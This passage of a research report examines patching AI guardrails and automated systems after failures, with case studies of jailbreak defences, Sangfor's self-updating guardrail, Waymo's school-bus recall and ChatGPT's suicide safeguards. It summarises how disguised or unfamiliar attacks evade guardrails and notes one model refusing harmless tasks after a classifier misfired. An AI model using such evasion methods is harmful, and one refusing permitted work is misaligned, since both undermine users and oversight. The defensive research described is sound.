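After retraining on one example of each attack strategy, the guardrail cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average. It cut the success rate of variants that the defender had not seen by 93.6%. The share of successful attacks that survived the fix was therefore sixteen times higher for the variants (6.4% against 0.4%).

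Pattern rules also worked well against the same attacks, cutting the success rate more than fifteenfold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants. The reminder sometimes worked better on the variants than on the original attacks, though it was weaker than the retrained guardrail overall.

Much of the guardrail's advantage came from the imitations. When the researchers trained it on the observed attacks alone, 12% of all attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they added a thousand imitations per strategy. The same imitations only halved the attack success rate against pattern rules. A developer who adds just the failed example to the training data therefore loses most of the benefit.

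All five fixes made the system refuse more harmless requests, though Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable. The retrained guardrail had the smallest increase, but the test favoured it. The researchers had set its threshold to preserve the old refusal rate, and they took its harmless training examples from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations they also used to measure refusals. They acknowledge that this probably explains part of the result.

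The researchers also chose the variants in advance, so nobody redesigned an attack after studying the fix. Attackers who do adapt have broken many published defences, some within hours of release. Peng and colleagues recommend rapid fixing mainly where a single failure does little harm, or where an attacker needs many exchanges to do damage. They say rapid fixing may not be enough if one reply can cause serious harm.

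### Failures in an unfamiliar form

The *Rapid Response* experiment assumes that someone recognises a successful attack after the reply has gone out. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) examined what happens before anyone notices. They gave LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail from Meta, 100 harmful requests in plain English, and it blocked 72% of them. When they put the same requests into three forms that its training had not covered, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

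Their own guardrail, AdaptiveGuard, measures how far each prompt lies from its training data. A prompt beyond a set distance is treated as unfamiliar and triggers a small update to the guardrail. In a test on ten forms of attack, this check caught 95.5% of the unfamiliar prompts. The guardrail then needed a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best performance against a new form, although some forms took many more.

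The prompts in unfamiliar forms were all harmful, so a guardrail that had started blocking everything in the new form would have scored 100%. Yang and colleagues tested harmless requests only in ordinary English.

### A guardrail that updates itself

The most detailed evidence from a product in use comes from the Chinese company Sangfor. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), which has produced most of the updates to Sangfor's commercial guardrail since April 2026. The guardrail is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

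Sangfor updates its guardrail after two kinds of failure. In the first, a familiar harmful request is disguised in a new way. Sangfor's security staff collect these from customers, their own test attacks, research papers and online forums, because automatic detection of new disguises has proved unreliable. In the second, the request is worded ordinarily, but the guardrail has never been trained on that kind of harm. Customers report most of these failures. One bank, for example, noticed that requests for help with gambling were getting through.

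A novelty detector looks for the rest. It turns each conversation *x* into a list of numbers, φ(*x*), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then finds the ten nearest training examples, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀, and averages their distances from the conversation:

*s*(*x*) = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(*x*), φ(*x*ᵢ))].

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a familiar conversation scores close to zero. The detector flags a conversation if it scores higher than 99% of the training examples do when compared with one another. It then groups similar flagged conversations and shows staff only groups with at least 30 members. Staff decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in what people talk about, or noise.

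The grouping keeps the workload manageable, since the detector would flag about 10,000 of every million conversations even if live traffic looked just like the training data. But a failure mode that occurs once in a million conversations would need about 30 million conversations to form a group. In Bishop and Bloomfield's model, waiting for 30 failures before each fix makes the *N*/(*et*) bound 30 times weaker. The detector is therefore suited to new harms that quickly become common, but is of little use against a heavy tail of very rare ones.

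Once staff have confirmed a failure and supplied at least 30 examples, the system makes its own training data. For a new disguise, a language model works out rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to requests from a pool of more than 100,000 that staff have already labelled. About half of these requests are harmless, so that the guardrail does not learn to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. For a new kind of harm, language models write pairs of similar-looking texts that differ in purpose, such as a guide to betting and a warning against it.

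Each round produces about 4,000 examples, which are checked for wrong labels and missing topics. The current guardrail then judges each example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong even once or is uncertain about, and adds a quarter to a half as many easy ones. It then retrains the guardrail from the original base model on everything kept so far, so staff can discard a bad round without it affecting the next one.

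Training only on mistakes, the most literal kind of patching, produced a much worse guardrail than training that also included easy examples. A guardrail trained only on the gambling examples that were hard for its predecessor missed 10% of the harmful requests and blocked 9% of the harmless ones. With some easy examples included, it missed 1.1% and blocked 1.5%.

### What Sangfor's results show

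The table tracks six threats in the order Sangfor fixed them. The scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful requests the guardrail catches with the share of its blocks that are correct. A perfect guardrail scores 100.

| Threat | First version | Just before its own fix | Just after | After all six fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disguise | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
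| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Second disguise | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Third disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The fixes worked well against the threats they were made for. They also worked on outside versions of the three disguises, rebuilt from published research, with final scores between 92 and 97. But they did little against threats that had not yet had a fix. Five rounds of updates for other threats raised the score on the third disguise by less than 11 points, and the round for that disguise then raised it by 28. On this evidence, one fix can remove thousands of similar failures, but a guardrail that has had many fixes may still be weak against the next new threat.

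An F1 score also may not show which kind of error a fix reduced. The fix for gambling cut the share of harmful requests missed from 57% in the first version to 1.1%. The fix for the second disguise barely changed the share of harmful requests caught, which rose from 97.4% to 97.7%, but it cut the share of harmless requests in that disguise that were blocked from 67% to 1.7%. AdaptiveGuard's test could not have revealed errors of this second kind.

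Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on these threats. Its detector flagged no examples of two of the three new kinds of harm, and only 20% to 60% of the examples of the other four threats. Ming and colleagues have an interest in the comparison, but the result is plausible because false claims and bad advice in everyday language do not look unusual.

Sangfor faced 15 new threats in two months, and SESG closed 14 of them. Staff took over the other after two failed attempts. It was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that write the examples handle poorly. Staff had previously managed three or four threats a month. Each automated fix took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Ming and colleagues say this is roughly a fifth of the time, but their ranges imply anywhere from about a fifth to three-fifths.

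"Closed" means the guardrail scored at least 95 on the company's own test of that threat and lost no more than 5 points on any earlier test. The company chose the threats, defined the harms, labelled the tests and picked the six examples to publish. Some of its categories, such as damage to national reputation, follow local content rules that people elsewhere would not call safety requirements.

The evaluation covers single requests and single exchanges but not longer conversations, and it gives no false-alarm rate for live traffic as a whole. Nobody reports whether attackers got around each fix after its release, which a customer would most want to know. The tests come from threats that someone had already noticed, so they don't measure how many others were still getting through.

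### From first failure to working fix

The 16 to 24 hours are only part of the patch lag, which runs from the first time a failure mode occurs until a working fix is in use everywhere. Sangfor's published times cover about two of the lag's five stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | Time with SESG |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone notices the failure | No figure |
| Diagnosis | Staff confirm it and describe its limits | About 2 hours |
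| Repair | The system writes and checks examples, then retrains the guardrail | 14 hours, or 22 with extra training |
| Validation | Tests compare new and old threats, and staff review the release | No separate figure |
| Rollout | The new version reaches every user | No figure |

Discovery can take the longest because many companies do not look for failures. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners who responded did not monitor how their models performed in use. They write that the later stages are slow because training a new large model can take months and cost millions of dollars, and even a prompt change or some further training can take days or weeks to make and test systematically.

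Validation is difficult partly because a good answer has no fixed wording. Murphy and Underwood describe a test that asks how many legs humans have and expects the answer "Two". A newer model might add that some people have one leg or none, and the test would mark this as a deviation. Developers often use another language model as the judge instead, but it may pass answers that should fail. In *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada et al., 2025), models received ten instructions at once. A judging model rated 66% of the answers as following all ten, while a program that checked each instruction found that only 21% did.

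Rollout adds more delay when developers test a new version on a few users before releasing it to the rest. The delay continues if the fix doesn't work, as happened with Waymo's early fixes for cars that passed stopped school buses.

The harm done during the lag depends on how heavily people use the system:

expected failures = failure rate × use per hour × hours.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant handles 40,000 conversations an hour, and a new failure mode makes it give a dangerous dose once in 100,000 conversations, or 0.4 times an hour. If parents report one wrong dose in twenty, the pharmacy learns of the problem after about 20 failures, which takes 50 hours. Diagnosis and repair by hand take another 65 hours, the middle of Sangfor's range, and validation and release take 24 hours more. Over the total lag of 139 hours, the expected number of failures is 0.4 × 139, or about 56.

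If automated repair takes 20 hours, the lag falls to 94 hours and the expected failures fall to about 38. Repair is more than three times as fast, but the number of failures falls by only a third because discovery still takes 50 hours. If parents reported half of all wrong doses, discovery would take about 5 hours, and the pharmacy would get the same reduction even with manual repairs.

Fast repair matters far more when an attacker is involved. If someone publishes the wording on the day the pharmacy discovers the problem, the failure rate might rise to 1 in 1,000 conversations, or 40 failures an hour. Manual repair and release would then allow about 3,560 further failures. Automated repair would reduce that to 1,760, which is still an unacceptable number of dangerous doses.

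### How many instructions a model can follow

The quickest patch is usually to add a sentence to the prompt, so prompts tend to grow. In 2025 there seemed to be a clear limit to how many instructions a model could follow. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested 20 models by asking each to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. At 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them.

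That limit is already out of date. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* reported that newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words in tests of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize, which sells tools for testing AI systems, cautions that the test measures only whether a model includes named words, not whether it follows other kinds of instruction.

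Results are much worse when the rules are harder and a single mistake counts as failure. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models for short essays that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules, including a word-count range, an exact closing sentence, and lists of required and forbidden words. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 94% of its answers with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40, and none of 160 answers with 80. No model obeyed all 80 rules in more than 2% of its answers.

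The two measures differ partly because of arithmetic. If a model obeys each of 500 rules 99% of the time, independently, it obeys all 500 in fewer than 1% of its answers. But Eliav also found that adding new rules made the model break old ones, which is more troubling for anyone who patches by instruction. Five of the rules were present in every test, and by the time there were 80 rules in all, almost no answers obeyed all five. Some of this may be due to conflict between rules, since a growing list of required words is hard to fit into a fixed length.

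The pharmacy's prompt falls between the two experiments. Most of its rules would apply only in certain conversations, so one broken rule about tone would not matter to a parent asking about a dose. But real prompts are harder in other ways. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier studies. In one, the best model fully obeyed fewer than 30% of the instructions taken from real applications. In another, compliance with even a single instruction fell by more than 11% over a 50-turn conversation. The review also reports that, with 150 to 200 instructions, 2025 models broke late instructions more often than early ones, so a developer who adds each patch to the end of the list may be putting it in the worst place.

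### Harmless requests refused and old abilities lost

Arize accidentally found another drawback of accumulated safeguards. As Arize's lists of ordinary words grew longer, Claude Opus 4.7 began refusing the task. Arize suspects that certain combinations of words set off a safety classifier, because refusals became less common after it removed words that a separate moderation tool had flagged as dangerous. Any filter that looks for combinations of words has more chances to make a mistake as a text gets longer.

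Sangfor's six fixes do not seem to have made its guardrail more prone to this kind of error. Its score on XSTest, a public test for exaggerated refusals, rose from 79.7 to 82.7, though seven of the nine other guardrails in the comparison still scored higher. The guardrail had become excellent on the six threats in its training data but remained mediocre at telling requests that only sound harmful from ones that are.

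Retraining can also damage abilities the developer did not mean to change. When Yang and colleagues updated every parameter of AdaptiveGuard, it typically blocked all the test attacks in the new form, but its F1 score on ordinary prompts was 80. When they updated only a small set of added parameters, it blocked nearly as many attacks and its score stayed at 85. The narrower update was better here because the old abilities depend mostly on parameters that it does not change.

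SESG guards against such losses by keeping old examples in the training data and testing every earlier threat before release. Its rule still allows each version to score up to 5 points below the previous one, so small losses could add up over many rounds, though they did not in the six published rounds. During the fifth round, an extra training stage raised the scores on all five threats that the guardrail had trained on, but lowered the score on the third disguise, which was not yet in its training data, from 73.2 to 68.7. Testing only past failures would not have shown this drop.

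### Training from written principles

A developer can also train a guardrail before anyone has seen a failure. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic describe one way to do this in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. They use language models to turn the list into many thousands of example conversations in different languages and styles, then train classifiers on these to check both questions and answers.

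In Anthropic's automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4% of the time against the model protected by classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions. A participant in a later public trial found one.

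*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, and the researchers report strong protection against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of attacks by testers. These figures are Anthropic's own and cover a narrow set of very dangerous subjects.

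The results suggest that a developer can train against a whole class of failures before an incident occurs. Written principles also make some later repairs simpler, because the developer can revise the text and generate new examples from it. But the principles cover only the harms their authors thought to include. For example, a guardrail trained to block recipes for chemical weapons would be no better at detecting a wrong dose of medicine for a two-year-old.

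## The record of deployed systems repaired after incidents

A fix that passes a developer's tests may still fail in use, where nobody chooses the situations in advance. Waymo's attempt to keep its driverless taxis from passing stopped school buses is unusually well documented. In the United States, a school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers generally have to stop until the lights go off and the arm goes back in. Waymo updated its software to address the problem in November 2025, and a year later the regulator was still asking whether the update had worked.

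### How the cars began passing buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street in Atlanta next to a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. A news report of the incident led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this incident, but the agency thought it very likely that there had been others because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

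Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. An ordinary software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. The older features had not caused this behaviour before the release.

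Most of the patch lag can also be calculated from the filing. The first event that Waymo later traced to this cause was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on. Waymo took 38 days from that event to notice the pattern, find the cause and decide to release a fix. The fix reached the first cars 6 days later and the rest after another 12, on 17 November. Discovery and diagnosis took up most of the 56 days, in which the fleet would drive about 16 million miles at its usual pace. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations for the behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

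### The violations in Austin

Most of the publicly known violations happened in Austin, Texas, where the school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that there had been five more violations since then. The district put the average at 1.5 violations a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*, and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school-run hours until it had a better fix. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo had "respectfully declined to stop operating".

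Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025) provides stronger evidence, reporting at least three later violations in Austin, after Waymo had installed the update.

Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about the district's letter, which listed 19 incidents. She asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at the times in question, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after looking at figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The word "recall" is a little misleading, because every affected car had received the software fix three weeks earlier and none went back to a garage.

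In early December the district also offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session, which a Waymo spokesperson described as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. That is not very surprising, because the session could show whether the cars recognised the lights on the different buses, but the fault in the recall filing arose when a car misjudged whether it was in another vehicle's way. Reproducing that might take traffic that a parking lot doesn't have.

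On 19 December a bus camera filmed a Waymo car that slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed the road. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin despite company saying software was updated* reports at least 22 such incidents in the school year by then, with children visible in seven of the videos. Waymo said it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The district had counted 24 incidents by mid-January.

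### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the January violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a bus stopped on an Austin street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a question to one of the remote assistants who advise Waymo's cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

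Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off.

The November fix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting. On 12 January the car had waited, but it then passed the bus because a person helping it remotely gave it the wrong answer. A change to the car's priorities could not have prevented that. A camera on the bus records both failures as the same kind of pass. A school district's count of passes therefore combines at least two failure modes, and it can keep rising even if the fix completely removed the first.

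In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, a letter sent to Waymo on 3 December 2025, NHTSA begins by asking the company to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which either the car or the assistant decides that the car may proceed.

### The recall query and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the fix was adequate and to find the cause of the later incidents. The agency describes "a large number of reported incidents" and states that most of those identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

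NHTSA's query is a set of questions, and the agency has not found that Waymo's software fix failed. It has also kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so the public knows only that more than half came after the fix.

That share says surprisingly little about whether the fix helped. Let the cars meet *E*₁ stopped buses before the fix and *E*₂ after it, and pass them illegally with probability *r*₁ before and *r*₂ after. Most of the violations come after the fix whenever

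*r*₂*E*₂ > *r*₁*E*₁, or equivalently *r*₂/*r*₁ > *E*₁/*E*₂.

The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete. If the investigation covered 27 more weeks of school after that, and the cars met the same number of buses each week, *E*₂ would be three times *E*₁. Most of the violations would then have come after the fix even if it had cut the violation rate by 60%. A bigger fleet would also raise the share of violations recorded after the fix, as would closer attention from schools and reporters once the story was in the news. In its letter of December 2025, the agency asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That number is needed to turn the count into a rate, but it has not been published.

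None of this rescues the fix. A 60% cut would be a poor result for a recall that was supposed to correct the defect.

Austin's own count is easier to interpret because the cameras were there throughout. The district had recorded 19 violations by its November letter and 24 by mid-January. Those 5 new violations came in about eight weeks, or five weeks of school if three are allowed for holidays. If the old average of 1.5 a week had continued, the expected number would have been 7 or 8, with about a 24% chance of 5 or fewer. The record up to January therefore doesn't establish whether the fix helped.

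Waymo's claim about citations would be much stronger evidence, if it is complete. The 12 citations in its recall filing came over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, ten weeks of school would produce about 17, and the chance of none would be practically zero. So unless Waymo's cars had stopped meeting school buses, or people had stopped issuing citations, something must have made violations much rarer by the spring. The November fix alone was probably not the cause, since violations continued for at least two months after it. Citations also depend on witnesses, so in a town whose buses have no cameras, a car could pass a bus without anyone reporting it.

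It is also unclear whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Austin's buses now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and School Bus Fleet cites officials who say that human drivers commit the vast majority. Humans would do so in any case, because they drive the vast majority of the cars. Waymo's 24 passes are about 0.7% of the roughly 3,500 recorded in half a year. Whether its cars did better or worse than the average driver depends on whether they made up more or less than 0.7% of the vehicles that met stopped buses. The missing number of encounters would settle this too.

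Other failures appeared while the school-bus question was unresolved. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026. One concerns cars that enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. The other followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The collision resembles Koopman's example of the construction worker holding a stop sign.

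Waymo had already updated its software for the second problem but had no remedy ready for the first. After California barred its cars from the state's freeways, Waymo took them off freeways nationwide. Shrinking the operating domain prevents the failure immediately, whatever its cause. Austin's school district had asked for a similar restriction a year earlier, for about eight hours a day.

### Fewer crashes and a failed repair

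When asked about the Austin videos, Waymo said its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) supports a figure of this size. It compared the crashes of Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, or about 12 times fewer, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

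All of the researchers worked for Waymo. The regulator requires the crash reports, so outsiders can check that side of the comparison. The figures for human drivers are less certain, because people don't report every minor crash to the police and the researchers had to estimate how many went unreported.

Even if every figure in the study is right, it doesn't answer the question about school buses. All of its miles were driven before the August 2025 release that caused the fault. Waymo has since extended its own comparison to 170.7 million miles, up to December 2025, which includes the period of the fault. But the passes in the recall filing caused no collisions, so a count of crashes would not include them. Encounters with stopped school buses are also too small a part of all driving to have much effect on an average.

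Waymo's cars may therefore prevent many injuries even if its school-bus fix was inadequate. The regulator asked specifically about the school-bus defect, and Waymo's pedestrian figures do not address it.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. The regulator investigated hundreds of crashes and concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States, nearly all it had sold there, and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and additional checks on the driver.

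In April 2024 the regulator opened a query into that remedy, and soon afterwards told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. As with Waymo, this count alone doesn't show whether the update helped, because two million cars will have some crashes after any update, and 20 could be a large improvement or none. The regulator had better reasons for concern. Its early tests of updated cars had raised doubts, and part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in and was easy for a driver to reverse. That is a weakness whatever the crash figures, because the inattentive drivers the safeguard was meant for could switch it off.

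This failure was also harder to patch than Waymo's because it came from how drivers behaved when the car was driving well, and a warning changes that behavior only if they respond to it. Drivers may take a new alert seriously for a week and then learn to silence it without looking up, which a test on the day of the update would not detect.

### ChatGPT and conversations about suicide

In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. In October it released a new version of the underlying model, GPT-5, trained with advice from more than 170 mental health clinicians, and published figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*.

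OpenAI tested the old and new versions on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The share of replies that met its standard rose from 77% to 91%, so the share that fell short dropped by about three-fifths. OpenAI estimated that in real conversations on the subject, replies that fell short became 65% less common.

This is better evidence than a count of incidents, because both versions faced the same conversations. But the test was the company's own, and an automated grader marked the replies against the company's standard. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a failure depends partly on who is judging. The test conversations were chosen for their difficulty, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. It is also impossible to tell from a 65% reduction alone how many bad replies are left.

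OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. If one in a hundred of them received a harmful reply, there would be 12,000 such replies every week, and a fix that removed 65% of them would leave 4,200.

The figures measure what the model writes, not whether fewer people came to harm. Harm is much harder to measure, because OpenAI would need to know what happened to users after they closed the conversation and what would have happened to them with the old version.

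### Why learning from accidents worked in aviation

Commercial aviation is the best argument for repairing systems after incidents. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety*, estimate that a passenger boarding a commercial flight in 1968–1977 had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed. By 2018–2022 the chance had fallen to about 1 in 13.7 million, a nearly fortyfold improvement. Better engines, radar and training also contributed, so repairs after accidents don't explain all of the improvement. But investigators traced many accidents to their causes, and regulators required airlines to address them.

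Aviation safety depended heavily on institutions, as one accident shows. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a Virginia mountainside because its crew and the controllers understood an approach clearance differently. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. After the crash, the US government required airliners to carry equipment that warns of approaching ground. In 1976 NASA began running a system through which pilots of any airline could report near misses confidentially, which let the industry learn from a near miss at one company before it became an accident at another.

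Several other conditions helped. Flight recorders preserve the last minutes of a flight, so investigators seldom have to guess what the aircraft did. The investigators are independent of the manufacturer and publish their findings. The regulator can require a repair on every aircraft of a type, or ground them all. Airlines know how many flights they make, so a fall in accidents can be measured per flight. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades with few changes, so a repair still applies to much the same machine ten years later.

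Driverless taxis meet some of these conditions better than aircraft do. Waymo owns every affected car, records each car's sensor data, and could update the whole fleet in 12 days, while an airline might need months to refit its aircraft. The NTSB, which investigates air crashes, is also investigating the Austin violations. But the design keeps changing, as when a release in August created the school-bus fault and another in November was supposed to remove it. The numbers outsiders would need to calculate a rate are also not public. Language models differ from aircraft even more in both respects, since companies replace them after months and most harmful conversations go undetected.

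Aviation has also had repairs that failed. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 because software responding to a faulty sensor pushed its nose down. Within about ten days, the US regulator ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond, while Boeing worked on a software change. Other 737 MAXs kept flying, and in March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia after the same software activated. The two accidents killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the model, for 20 months in the United States. The reminder to pilots was a patch that relied on them to catch the software's error within seconds, which the 2018 crash had already shown was difficult.

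### What before-and-after figures leave open

In every one of these cases, someone compares failures before and after a fix, but the fix is almost never the only thing that changed. Waymo's November release contained other improvements to its cars' behaviour around school buses, so even a sharp drop in violations would not show which change had caused it. How often the cars encounter school buses also changes with the school calendar and with each expansion of the service.

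Timing also biases the record, because companies tend to act after a run of failures, and some runs are bad luck. If a system fails twice a month on average, it will occasionally fail five times in a month, and the next month will probably be better whether or not anyone changes the software. A developer who patches after every bad month will therefore see improvement after most patches, including those that do nothing. Luck is a poor explanation in Waymo's case, because the company had found a definite cause for its fault. This bias is a more serious worry for language models, because developers often add an instruction without knowing why the model went wrong.

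A comparison group would solve most of these problems. Between 5 and 17 November, some of Waymo's cars had the fix and others did not. If Waymo had chosen at random which cars to update first, both groups would have encountered the same buses in the same weeks, and a difference in their citations would have been good evidence of the effect of the release as a whole. But at 1.7 citations a week, the whole fleet could be expected to receive only about three in those 12 days, far too few to compare. To collect enough, Waymo would have had to leave the fault in half its cars for months while they drove past children.

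That would be indefensible for a fault this dangerous, but it may be reasonable for a mild one, and many companies already release changes to a random share of their users. The other way to compare the old and new software is to replay recorded encounters in simulation with each version. This puts no child at risk, and the developer can run as many encounters as it likes, but the result depends on which encounters it chooses to replay.

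## What testing can show: coverage and failure rates

Tests, including replays of recorded encounters, can show what the developer has tried and how often the system fails in use. The usual measure of what has been tried is coverage, the share of a defined set of situations, combinations or internal states that the tests have exercised. Tests can show how often the system fails in use only if their inputs occur in the same proportions as they do in use.

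Suppose the pharmacy tests its assistant with one question about each of the 1,000 products it sells, and the assistant always gets the same 10 wrong. The tests cover the whole catalogue and show a 1% failure rate. But suppose half of customers' questions are about a single painkiller and the rest are spread evenly across the other products. Customers will then get wrong answers about half the time if that painkiller is among the 10, and about 0.5% of the time if it isn't.

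### Scenarios and combinations of conditions

Developers of driverless cars usually define coverage over scenarios, which are short sequences of events such as a cyclist overtaking at a junction in the rain. A developer who has tested 475 of the 500 scenario types in its catalogue has 95% coverage. That figure leaves out every type that nobody thought to list. People in yellow raincoats, for example, would have been missing before Koopman's team noticed the problem. The figure also counts every type equally, although the 25 untested types could make up half of all driving or almost none of it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) therefore describes an operating domain by which scenarios it contains and how often each occurs. The same car on the same streets can have different failure probabilities in winter and summer, because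 rain, darkness and glare occur in different proportions.

Combinations are harder to cover than single conditions. Twenty conditions that are each present or absent, such as rain, darkness or a cyclist, form about a million combinations, which would take two years to test at one minute each. But if a failure needs only two of the conditions, the developer can cover every pair with eight tests.

In the first test, all 20 conditions are absent. Each condition is present in four of the other seven tests, with a different set of four for each condition. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so there are enough sets for all 20. Any two conditions are both absent in the first test, and both present in at least one other, because two sets of four tests chosen from seven must overlap. Since their sets are the same size but differ, at least one test has the first condition without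 the second, and another has the second without the first. The eight tests therefore include all four settings of all 190 pairs.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gave a reason to think that testing small combinations of conditions might be enough. In the software studied, including medical devices and a web browser, one or two conditions triggered most failures, and no failure needed more than six. This was ordinary code, in which programmers had written the conditions explicitly. Koopman's stop-sign example requires a person, a pole and a sign together. If the person appears in tests 2, 3, 4 and 5, the pole in 2, 6, 7 and 8, and the sign in 3, 4, 6 and 7, every pair appears in at least one test, but no test contains all three.

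Because the system is probabilistic, it can pass a test once and fail the same test later. Suppose a certain pair of conditions makes the system fail 1 time in 100, and only one of the eight tests contains that pair. Running each test once covers the pair but will miss the failure 99% of the time. The developer would have to run each test about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

### Neuron coverage

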